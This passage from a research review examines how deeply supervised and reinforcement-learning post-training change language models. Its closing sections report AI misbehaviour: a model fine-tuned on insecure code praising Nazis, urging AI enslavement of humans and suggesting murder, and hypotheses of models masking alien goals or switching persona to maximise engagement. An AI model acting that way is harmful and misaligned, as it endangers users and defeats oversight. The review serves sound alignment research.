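Stitching together layers from the base and fine-tuned models suggested that the effects of fine-tuning came from earlier layers, although a change in readout might be expected to come from the last ones. Supervised fine-tuning lowered Apertus's d′ on the textbook summaries from 0.43 to −0.04. Combining the base model's first 8 layers with the fine-tuned model's other 24 gave a d′ of 0.59, while combining the fine-tuned model's first 8 with the base model's other 24 gave −0.50. In OLMo 2, the first 6 fine-tuned layers were enough to produce the whole decline. The repair of negation depended mainly on layers 9 to 16 in both models.

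These hybrids are imperfect evidence because some did better or worse than both models they came from. On the chats, hybrids with only the first 8 fine-tuned layers also did not reproduce the effect of fine-tuning, which appeared only with 16.

Patching located the difference in the part of the prompt after the textbook summaries. Halfway up the network, swapping the states of the summaries changed nothing, but swapping the states at the question and the answer cue raised the fine-tuned Apertus from −0.04 to 0.41, almost the base model's level. The probe results were consistent with this. Probes trained on a base model's states for the text worked almost as well on the post-trained model, while probes trained at the last position lost much of their accuracy in the upper layers. However, many of the text probes were at maximum accuracy, so they could have missed small changes.

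In OLMo 2, inserting the fine-tuned model's states for a negated statement into the base model lower in the network, at layer 12, transferred 82% of the repair, and the base model's upper layers processed them correctly. In Apertus, inserting the statement's states never transferred more than 23%. Laubrock's general conclusion that post-training changes readout therefore fits the authorship results better than the negation results, because fine-tuning clearly changed how OLMo 2 represented the negated statement.

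The stitching results and the 2010 finding that the first layer changed least could both occur in the same model, although they seem to conflict. The 2010 researchers looked at how much the features had changed, while Laubrock tested which layers' weights could alter the answer. A small change in an early layer can have a large effect because every later layer works on its output.

### Teaching a model which signal to use

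Laubrock also tested whether training examples can determine the readout. Several copies of the OLMo 2 base model trained on the same 20,000 ordinary conversations. One group also trained on about 2,000 authorship judgments of German news articles with correct labels, and another trained on the same articles with random labels.

| Test texts | d′ after correct labels | d′ after random labels |
|---|---|---|
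| New news articles | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chats | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the models' judgments of three kinds of text but worsened their judgments of chats, although probes could still identify who wrote the chats about as well as before. To explain the failure, Laubrock trained a probe on news articles in the original base model and applied it to the chats. The probe ranked them the wrong way round, and its scores for individual chats correlated at 0.68 with those of the models trained on correct labels, compared with 0.04 for the models trained on random labels.

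This is the study's best evidence for elicitation. A few thousand examples taught the model to answer with a signal it had already computed, even on texts where that signal was misleading. However, the experiment used low-rank adapters on a single base model, and training on ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the decline that followed OLMo 2's official fine-tuning. The official data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true, but Laubrock's keyword search found none to judge authorship. That would explain why post-training repaired one judgment and not the other, although the search could have missed examples.

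### What the output layer can supply

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, define "superficial" by location (this is a different group from the one that mapped basins). They count as superficial whatever a base model can gain by retraining its output layer alone. This layer is a matrix W that turns the final internal state h into a score for every possible next token:

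scores = (W + ΔW) h

The group froze everything below the output layer and trained ΔW, a change to that layer's weights, to match the post-trained model's token probabilities. For any given text, the hidden state h that feeds into the output layer stays the same, so the new layer can only change how the model picks the next token from h.

The table gives percentages for the base model, the base model with a retrained output layer, and the developer's post-trained model, in that order. An answer counts as harmful if a GPT model gave it the worst possible grade.

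| Model | Harmful answers | Correct mathematics answers | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66 / 0 / 0 | 3.7 / 14.0 / 23.0 | 34 / 66 / 68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 / 0 / 0 | 6.6 / 22.6 / 32.4 | 23 / 55 / 71 |
| Mistral 7B | 92 / 12 / 6 | 22.4 / 27.7 / 44.0 | 33 / 64 / 75 |
| Qwen 3B | 29 / 0 / 0 | 63.8 / 67.0 / 72.3 | 40 / 65 / 74 |

The retrained layer accounted for nearly all of the safety gain and also reduced a separate toxicity score to zero in every model. It accounted for 58% of the gain in mathematics for the Llama models, 38% for Qwen, and about a quarter for Mistral. For the Llama models, it also accounted for 78% of the gain in truthfulness.

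An arithmetic error illustrates the remaining gap between Llama 2 with the new layer and the post-trained model. Asked for the total price of some pastries, Llama 2 with the new layer laid out the steps like an assistant and got all three multiplications right, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The post-trained model got the correct total of $694.

Although the new layer is shallow, it has about 131 million weights for Llama 2 7B, and the group trained it on questions from the same four tests. This may partly explain why it did better than LIMA's 1,000 examples or the URIAL prompt, neither of which targeted those tests.

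The output layer is also an arbitrary boundary. A base model might compute something useful in a middle layer and lose it before the last one. Retraining the output layer could not recover it, so Chen and colleagues would count the improvement as deep even though the base model already had the information. In Laubrock's base models, a linear probe two thirds of the way up could perfectly distinguish true negated statements from false ones. If the boundary were there, the repair would count as superficial, although the weights that produced it are in the middle layers. Task complexity avoids this problem because it measures how much information an adaptation needs, regardless of which layer receives it.

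Post-training can make even superficial changes, such as those to answering style, outside the output layer. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found this layer virtually identical in the base and instruct versions of Gemma-2-2B, but substantially rearranged in the instruct version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Gemma's instruct version must therefore have acquired its answering style through changes in other layers. Such changes can make information easier for an unchanged output layer to use. According to *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), the internal directions that represent a choice of tool line up with the output directions for the tool's name 1.5 to 1.9 times more strongly after instruction tuning.

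### Reused mechanisms

Another way to judge how deeply fine-tuning changes a model is to find the parts of the base model that perform a task and check whether the fine-tuned model still uses them. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave models a list such as "The apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q" and asked what one of the boxes contained. Attention heads move information between tokens, and a circuit of 72 of them was enough to match Llama-7B's full accuracy of 66%.

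Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82%. With only the same 72 heads, they reached 73% and 72%, so fine-tuning had improved the original circuit. But when Prakash and colleagues searched these models for circuits from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original ones. Fine-tuning had evidently also brought in new heads, although the paper's title mentions only the improvement to existing mechanisms.

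Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how preference training reduces toxic language in GPT-2 medium. Some of the model's units each add a fixed vector to its internal state, which makes insults more likely. Training more than halved the toxicity score but left these vectors almost unchanged, with cosine similarities above 0.99. Training also slightly shifted the states that reach these units, so the units became less active. Lee and colleagues brought the toxic language back by reactivating them.

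Recent studies have found similar reuse. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the mechanism by which a user's stated opinion sways a model's answer already existed in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Instruction tuning more than doubled the effect of the heads that carry the opinion, from 0.051 to 0.116, but hardly changed the effect of those that retrieve the answer. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compared five base models with their instruct versions and found that instruction tuning barely changed how much their subject–verb agreement circuits overlapped across languages. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) likewise concludes that post-training tunes a mechanism formed in pretraining, which routes cues to the answer.

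All these researchers chose a behaviour that the base model already showed and looked for its mechanism, so they were likely to find reuse. Their results can't show how often post-training builds a mechanism for something the base model couldn't do.

### Features present before and after

A crosscoder allows a broader search by learning one dictionary of features from the internal states of both models, with a separate direction for each feature in each model. If a feature's direction shrinks to zero in the base model, the feature seems to belong only to the post-trained one.

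*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that a feature can appear to be chat-only when the base model also has it. The standard crosscoder method penalises long directions, so it may omit a feature that is weak in the base model, or describe the same content there with other features. In Gemma 2 2B, it labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most of them were also detectable in the base model.

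A version without this penalty found more features that were truly specific to the chat model. Some responded to false claims by the user, others to questions about the model's own experiences or to particular reasons for refusing. About 40% were active mainly on the template tokens that mark where a turn begins or ends, which agrees with Laubrock's finding that much of the change occurs between the text and the answer.

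To test whether such features matter, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's states at the middle layer and ran the result through the chat model's upper layers. On the first few tokens of the answer, the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, while the other half closed 6%. The superficial alignment hypothesis depends on whether such features are new or are old ones that have become active in different circumstances, and Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish the two.

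The results also depend on the type of dictionary. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning strengthened formatting features and suppressed features linked to breakdowns such as stray code or endless blank lines. That general pattern held across five types of dictionary, but the features identified by sparse and dense dictionaries matched hardly more often than expected by chance.

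### Changes these methods can miss

A probe finds only the property it was trained to find, so every existing probe could work as before even if post-training added a computation that nobody had labeled. Dictionaries can find unlabeled properties, but they don't capture everything either. Over full answers, the part of the states that the Gemma dictionaries failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the difference between the two models as the part they captured.

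Comparisons of model internals can also miss small changes spread over many layers. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) re-examined the explanation by Lee's group, which had looked only at the most obvious units, in GPT-2 medium and three newer models. They set the 256 most toxic units in each base model to their activity levels after preference training. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity. The rest came from slight shifts across the whole network, with a little over half of all units moving away from the toxic direction and the others towards it.

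Most of these comparisons also give both models the same prewritten text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that this can hide differences. When an instruct model read text it had not written, the directions of seven of eight features resembled those in the base model, with cosines of 0.33 to 0.74. When it generated its own text, the cosines for all eight were negative, between −0.06 and −0.38, although the features kept much the same arrangement relative to one another. Laubrock's models gave only one-word verdicts on texts they were shown, so those tests could not detect a change that appears only when a model writes at length.

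## Reinforcement learning: making known solutions likelier or finding new ones

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can raise a model's score on competition mathematics by tens of points, but researchers disagree about why. A model that once solved a problem in one of fifty tries and now solves it nearly every time is more reliable, but it may not have learned to do anything new. To distinguish new abilities from greater reliability, researchers let the base model and the trained model try each problem many times.

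### Scoring many attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's pass@k is the chance of solving a problem at least once in k tries, averaged over its problems. Suppose a base model solves every problem with probability 0.05 per try, while a trained model solves 80% of the problems with probability 0.9 per try and never solves the rest. With one try, the base model scores 5% and the trained model 72%. With 100 tries, the base model scores 99.4% and the trained model 80%. The base model overtakes the trained model at about 32 tries.

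In practice nobody knows p. Researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of k answers would include at least one of them:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If one of 10 answers is correct, pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 50%.

### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving them up to 1,024 tries at each problem. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For coding and problems with pictures, they started from instruction-tuned models. The trained models solved more problems when given one try, but their starting models usually caught up within tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva,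 a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when both had 128 tries.

The sets of solved problems overlapped almost completely. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those and no others. In a block of about 50 coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, only one of which the starting model had missed.

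To follow the change over time, the group trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested it on other problems. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
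| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the improvement at k = 1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss at k = 256 came later. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, all six trained models beat the base model at k = 256 on MATH500, by 0.2 to 1.2 points, and three beat it on the Omni-MATH test. These margins are small enough to be chance, but they make the comparison less clear-cut than the paper's claim that base models consistently overtake trained ones. The figures better support a weaker claim, that training more than doubled the success rate per try but hardly changed which problems the model could solve at all.

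The group also checked how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model, and found that they resembled the answers the base model was most likely to give. This check covered only two problems.

By this test, fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, unlike reinforcement learning, extended what the model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning scored well above its base model at every k.

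### Lucky guesses

A correct final answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. A base model's high score at large k might therefore include many problems it got right by chance.

Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed easily guessed problems, the base model had at least one for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6.

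These samples are small, and the standard for "sound" reasoning was generous in at least one case. The paper prints two base-model solutions to AIME problems as examples of correct reasoning. One uses a valid method but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The final answer is still right because the model subtracts one total from the other, which cancels the two errors.

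Lucky guesses can't explain the whole pattern, because the curves also crossed in coding, where a guessed program almost never passes the tests.

### Better sampling from the base model

If reinforcement learning only raises the probability of answers that were already likely under the base model, a better sampling method should be able to do the same without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this by drawing whole answers with probability proportional to p(y)^α, where p(y) is the base model's probability for answer y and α is 4.

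This differs from the usual practice of lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose opening A leads to one possible answer, with probability 0.4, and opening B leads to two, each with probability 0.3. Sharpening the first token alone compares 0.4⁴ with 0.6⁴ and picks B 84% of the time. Sharpening whole answers compares 0.4⁴ with 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴ and picks A 61% of the time. Sharpening whole answers therefore favours openings that lead to one likely answer over those that lead to several less likely ones.

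Nobody can list all possible answers, so the program writes a draft, picks a random position and rewrites everything after it. It then chooses between the old and new versions according to their probabilities, and repeats the process. On MATH500 this took about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, though *Power-SMC* (2026) later reported similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

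| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (coding) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sharpened whole answers | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, low temperature alone gave two thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning, and sharpening whole answers gave 87%. At large k, the sharpened sampler matched the base model, while the trained model did worse. Karan and Du report even larger advantages for sharpening in coding with another model, Phi-3.5-mini, but that comparison is weak because reinforcement learning on mathematics had lowered the model's coding score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

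The method did much less for newer models and harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen3-4B and compared it with sampling at a fairly low temperature. On MATH500, it raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. On AIME problems, it did not consistently improve accuracy, and the share of answers that ended in endless repetition doubled.

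Zhang and colleagues then had the base model write each answer, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 times in an average answer. On 120 AIME problems, accuracy was 18.4% with this method, compared with 10.0% for the base model alone and 19.3% for the trained model alone.

A good part of this came from the first word of the answer. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2%. But inserting "Wait" by rule at fixed kinds of places cut accuracy to 4.5%, although the trained model wrote the word almost six times per answer. The base model can evidently carry out most of a solution, but it often chooses the wrong next step at points where the trained model has learned a better one.

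These results show that reinforcement learning changes which option the model prefers at some steps, so the simplest account, that it only sharpens the base model's existing preferences, is wrong. Such a change could still count as bringing out an existing ability if the better option was already among the base model's likely choices.

### Reweighting the reference model

There is a mathematical reason to expect reinforcement learning to stay within what the base model can do. It follows from the objective in the first section, reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference model:

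E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

To find the best possible π, define a new distribution that multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log Z(x) + β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

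Putting this into the objective cancels the reference model from the logarithms and leaves

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best solution. The target of training with this penalty is therefore a reweighted copy of the reference model.

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the odds of success rise by a factor of exp(1/β), which is 148 when β = 0.2. A success rate of 5% becomes 89%, but a rate of one in a million becomes only about one in 6,700, and a rate of zero stays at zero.

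The formula also implies that perfect reweighting raises the success rate on every problem that the reference model can sometimes solve. It therefore raises pass@k at every k and can never make the curves cross, which the debate about pass@k tends to overlook. It also keeps the relative probabilities of different correct answers the same, so it doesn't favour one correct method over another. If a trained model solves fewer problems than its base model at large k, the actual training must have departed from this ideal in some way.

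Actual training departs from the formula in many ways. It uses a limited number of samples, and all problems share the same weights, so improving performance on one can hurt performance on another. Many runs have no penalty, including those in *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) and most of those by Yue's group. When Yue's group added a weak penalty, accuracy at k = 1 stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower, which one would not expect from the formula.

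Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, used a penalty in the first stage of training a trillion-parameter model, but replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. If each round reached its ideal solution, ten rounds would multiply the odds by exp(10/β), so the penalty does not hold the model near the original base. It mainly kept training stable, and a smaller model's training collapsed without it.

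### How training gains and loses problems

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the losses to continued training on problems that the model can already solve. In a typical run, the model tries each problem eight times. If one try succeeds, the success rate is probably near 1 in 8, and at that rate the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about 10⁻¹⁵. Further training on the problem therefore can't noticeably raise pass@256. It can only make the model more reliable, and it does so by concentrating probability on the solutions that the model samples most often.

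Their experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B fit this account. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the group trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight tries, pass@256 rose above the base model's. The model had no correct answers to imitate on those problems, so it could learn only by making its wrong answers less likely and trying others.

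During ordinary training, the model also began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times. But it failed a larger number that the base model had solved, so the total fell and hid the gains. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning does extend what a model can solve. Their evidence shows that a model can start solving new problems even as its total falls, but 256 failures don't prove that the base model couldn't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in 500 tries has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

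Another reply to Yue's group is that their runs were too short and their tasks too familiar. Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged training on a wide range of tasks enables a model to solve problems that its starting model fails to solve in any number of attempts. They penalized the model for diverging from a reference model, which they reset periodically. Their starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, so the experiment compares two stages of post-training rather than a trained model with a pure base model.

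Longer training alone doesn't seem to be enough to find new solutions, since the longest run in the Omni-MATH table had the lowest pass@256. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found both effects on a small scale. After training seemed to level off, another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. But in a separate test of 29 school mathematics problems whose answers reinforcement learning had corrected, the base model solved every one within 64 tries.

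*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these findings. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's only when pretraining had covered the task lightly and the training problems were just beyond what the model could reliably solve. Pretraining covers mathematics and coding heavily, so researchers who test on standard benchmarks in those subjects are likely to find that reinforcement learning makes known solutions likelier rather than finding new ones.

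### Combining familiar skills

A model might also do something new by combining skills it already has. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. They drew each solution as a tree, with smaller calculations as its branches. After reinforcement learning, models could solve games with more numbers than in training and produce trees with shapes that were absent from training. The models learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones.

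*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters solved 69.4% of these chains, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on single problems. Solving each part more reliably could explain the gain, without the model having learned a new skill. If the three parts are independent and each is solved with probability p, the whole chain is solved with probability p³, so p only has to rise from 74% to 89%.

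In other experiments, skills combined less readily. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two mathematical skills separately through reinforcement learning mostly failed when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

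*Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended a model's skill to chains of three to five problems when the supervised examples included chains of two. When the examples included no chains, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model had every individual skill. The paper notes that this conflicts with an earlier study by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills. On this evidence, reinforcement learning can extend a pattern well beyond the supervised examples, but often only if the model has already begun to learn it.

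### Possible in principle and reachable in practice

A language model gives nearly every sequence of tokens some probability, however small. In that sense, a base model can write any proof, but so can a program that picks tokens at random. If any probability above zero counts as being able to produce an answer, the claim that reinforcement learning creates nothing new is trivially true.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a more useful standard. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce within practical limits on sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes behaviours in that set more reliable, while capability creation adds new behaviours to it.

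They compare the possible behaviours to a landscape. Some lie in basins and appear under ordinary sampling. Others lie in tails and appear only after many tries. Reinforcement learning can make these common and raise scores sharply, but by this definition it creates nothing. Behaviours behind a barrier require a long series of unlikely steps, which ordinary sampling almost never completes. The model cannot reach the most distant behaviours without new information, tools or a different kind of training.

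Training can put a long proof within a model's reach just by making it about twice as likely to get each step right, even if the base model could already do every step. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in 10³⁰ tries, which is more than any computer could ever make. If training raises the success rate to 99% per step, the model will complete the proof 37% of the time.

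Search can cross the same barrier without training. If a checker can confirm each step and save the progress so far, the base model needs about two tries per step, or 200 in all. Li and Liu therefore put more weight on how a system finds and keeps promising attempts than on whether its training method is called supervised or reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on solutions found by search can create a capability, while reinforcement learning close to a reference model may only elicit one the model already has. The trillion-parameter project supports the claim about supervised fine-tuning. Tang's group fine-tuned the original base model on shortened answers from the model trained by reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model scored 88.1% on AIME 2026, compared with 84.2% for the model that had written the answers.

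Li and Liu accept that, under their definition, the boundary between elicitation and creation depends on how many tries the model is allowed. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 tries has a 2.5% chance of solving it within 256 tries, but is almost certain to solve it within 100,000. The same training could count as creation for a user who can run only a few hundred tries and as elicitation for a laboratory that can run 100,000. Pass@k also assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer among the k attempts. Without a checker, a correct proof among 255 wrong ones is of little use, and a model that gets it right the first time can do something for its user that the base model could not.

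Tang and colleagues suggest that a single run can involve both elicitation and creation at different stages. They describe an early "discovery" phase, when the model starts to solve more problems, and a longer "sharpening" phase, when it becomes more reliable on them. But they also say that discovery unlocks dormant pathways, which would make it the elicitation of solutions that were already possible but very unlikely.

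### Whether "small" still fits

Post-training has taken up a larger share of computing budgets since 2023, when it was natural to think of it as a small addition to an expensive model. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 cost about 5% as much as pretraining. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, the same developers put the post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. xAI said in July 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 "at pretraining scale", which would make it close to half of the total. These figures all suggest that post-training is no longer cheap, though they don't measure quite the same thing and developers publish few of them.

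Reinforcement learning can still make only a small change to the weights, as it did in Olmo 3, and it often leaves most of the stored values untouched. It also doesn't need many trainable parameters. In a model with 8 billion parameters, Kazakov and Javat got as good a result from an adapter with 2.7 million parameters as from any larger adapter of the same type.

The added information is also small when measured by the length of a program. In the first stage of the trillion-parameter project, the model made at most about 33 million attempts, assuming 4,000 steps with 512 questions each and 16 attempts per question. Each attempt could earn one point for a correct answer and one for the right format, so the rewards total no more than about 8 megabytes. The model's weights take up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits each. As with supervised fine-tuning, a program much shorter than the weights could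 in principle repeat the run.

But measuring added information by program length ignores how long the program has to run. The rules of Go and a training script fit into a short program, and AlphaGo Zero used little more than that to learn to play better than any human. By this measure, it received almost no information from outside, although it discovered a great deal by playing millions of games against itself. So when training consists of search, a small amount of added information is not evidence that the model only learned to use what it already had. The superficial alignment hypothesis is safer to assume for fine-tuning on a thousand examples of good answers than for a month of training by trial and error.

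### What frontier results can show

The strongest models now score near the maximum on tests still treated as hard in studies of pass@k. Tang and colleagues list 98.3% on AIME 2026 for GPT-5.5 and 98.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 2026, frontier models also proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and they can't have copied those proofs from their pretraining data because nobody had written them.

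A new proof is compatible with either account of reinforcement learning. It might combine steps that the base model already found likely, as in the example of the 100-step proof, or depend on ways of reasoning that appeared only during training. It might also come more from the search around the model, which uses many attempts, tools and a proof checker, than from any change in the weights. The base checkpoints of these models are not public, so outside researchers can't measure how often the same system would have succeeded without post-training.

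The results rule out the idea that a model limited to what its base model can produce is also limited to what people already know. They also cast doubt on whether the evidence from small open models applies to larger models trained for longer, since most of the evidence on pass@k comes from models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and fairly short training runs. The developers could make the missing comparison by giving the base checkpoint the same tools, checker and number of attempts as the finished model, along with a few worked examples to show the form of the answer, and counting how many of the proofs it finds.

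## Values and safety behaviour: how deep the changes go

Pass@k measures what a model can do, but safety also depends on what it tends to do, such as whether it tells the truth or refuses a dangerous request. Developers train these tendencies mostly in post-training, which may create new ones or may only make the model favour some of the many characters it learned to imitate from its pretraining text.

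### The persona selection model

To predict the next line of a quarrel or a detective story, a language model needs some representation of what each person knows and wants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that base models therefore learn to simulate many characters, or "personas", including real people, fictional people and AI systems. In their account, post-training selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the finished system behaves. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, and they credit the basic idea to earlier writers.

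The account gives a rule for predicting the effects of fine-tuning. Ask what sort of character would give this answer to this prompt, and expect training to make the Assistant more like that character. A strict version treats each training example as evidence in a calculation of probability:

P(character | answer) ∝ P(answer | character) × P(character)

Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the Assistant is careful rather than malicious, and that a careful programmer leaves a security hole in 1% of answers and a malicious one in 50%. One answer with a hole raises the probability that the Assistant is malicious from 1% to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. But if the user had asked for insecure code, both kinds of programmer would have written it equally often, so the odds would not have changed.

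Marks and colleagues cite several experiments that fit the rule. One group trained a model on sentences stating that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Another model, trained to use archaic bird names, also stated that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might.

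Other evidence comes from inside the models. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of internal activity that control character traits, and Marks and colleagues report that prompts and fine-tuning shift the same patterns. They also cite a direction in the internal states that separates the Assistant from other characters and already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes could read emotion from base models as well as from instruction-tuned ones. This is good evidence that post-training reuses existing representations, though a probe can't show which dispositions a model will act on. Marks and colleagues add that reused representations may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would overestimate the reuse.

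They consider the strict version too strong. In one test, the user's message says that a coin flip will decide whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets a task it prefers or one it avoids, and the model has to complete the message with the result. In one example, it gave the result that led to the preferred task a probability of 88% and the other result 1%. Over 50 versions of the test, the base model mostly stayed near 50%. Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions even for text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing.

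There are several ways to explain this. At one extreme, which Marks and colleagues call the operating system view, the model only runs a simulation and all its goals belong to the simulated characters. On this view, the Assistant's preferences have leaked into the rest of the simulation. At the other extreme, the model has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. An intermediate possibility is that post-training builds a simple mechanism that switches between characters. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, it could learn to change character whenever a user lost interest. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters had that goal.

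Marks and colleagues don't know how completely their account explains current systems. One argument for it is that the less a model learns in post-training, the more of its behaviour must come from characters in the pretraining text. They expect this argument to weaken as post-training grows. Reinforcement learning can also train networks from random weights to pursue goals without any such characters. They cite conflicting evidence on whether post-training gives language models new capabilities. Without having measured it, they say the account did not seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training.

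### Insecure code and hostile answers

A result from early 2025 has become the main test case for the account. Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit research organisation Truthful AI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the data mentioned the flaws. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model then sometimes praised the Nazis, said that AI should enslave humans, or suggested murder to a user who was tired of their husband. The group called this emergent misalignment.

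The technology news site The Decoder describes the main controls, which the table combines with the rates that Quanta reports.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| None (the original GPT-4o) | almost none |
| 6,000 answers with insecure code | 20% on selected questions, 5.9% on a larger set |
| 500 answers with insecure code | few |
| Secure code for the same requests | none |
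| Insecure code that users had requested for teaching | none |

The last row is the most informative. The answers were the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, so writing it was no sign of malice. The model evidently responded to what the code implied about its author, as the persona account predicts. The strict probability calculation fits less well, because a few dozen examples should have made it almost certain that the author was malicious, but 500 examples had little effect, and even after 6,000 the model answered most questions normally.

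*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* offers another interpretation, that fine-tuning may have made the model's answers less polished without giving it bad intentions. When asked in the replication what it would do as ruler of the world, the model said it would make kindness mandatory. GPT-4o would never have answered like that, but the answer is hardly sinister.

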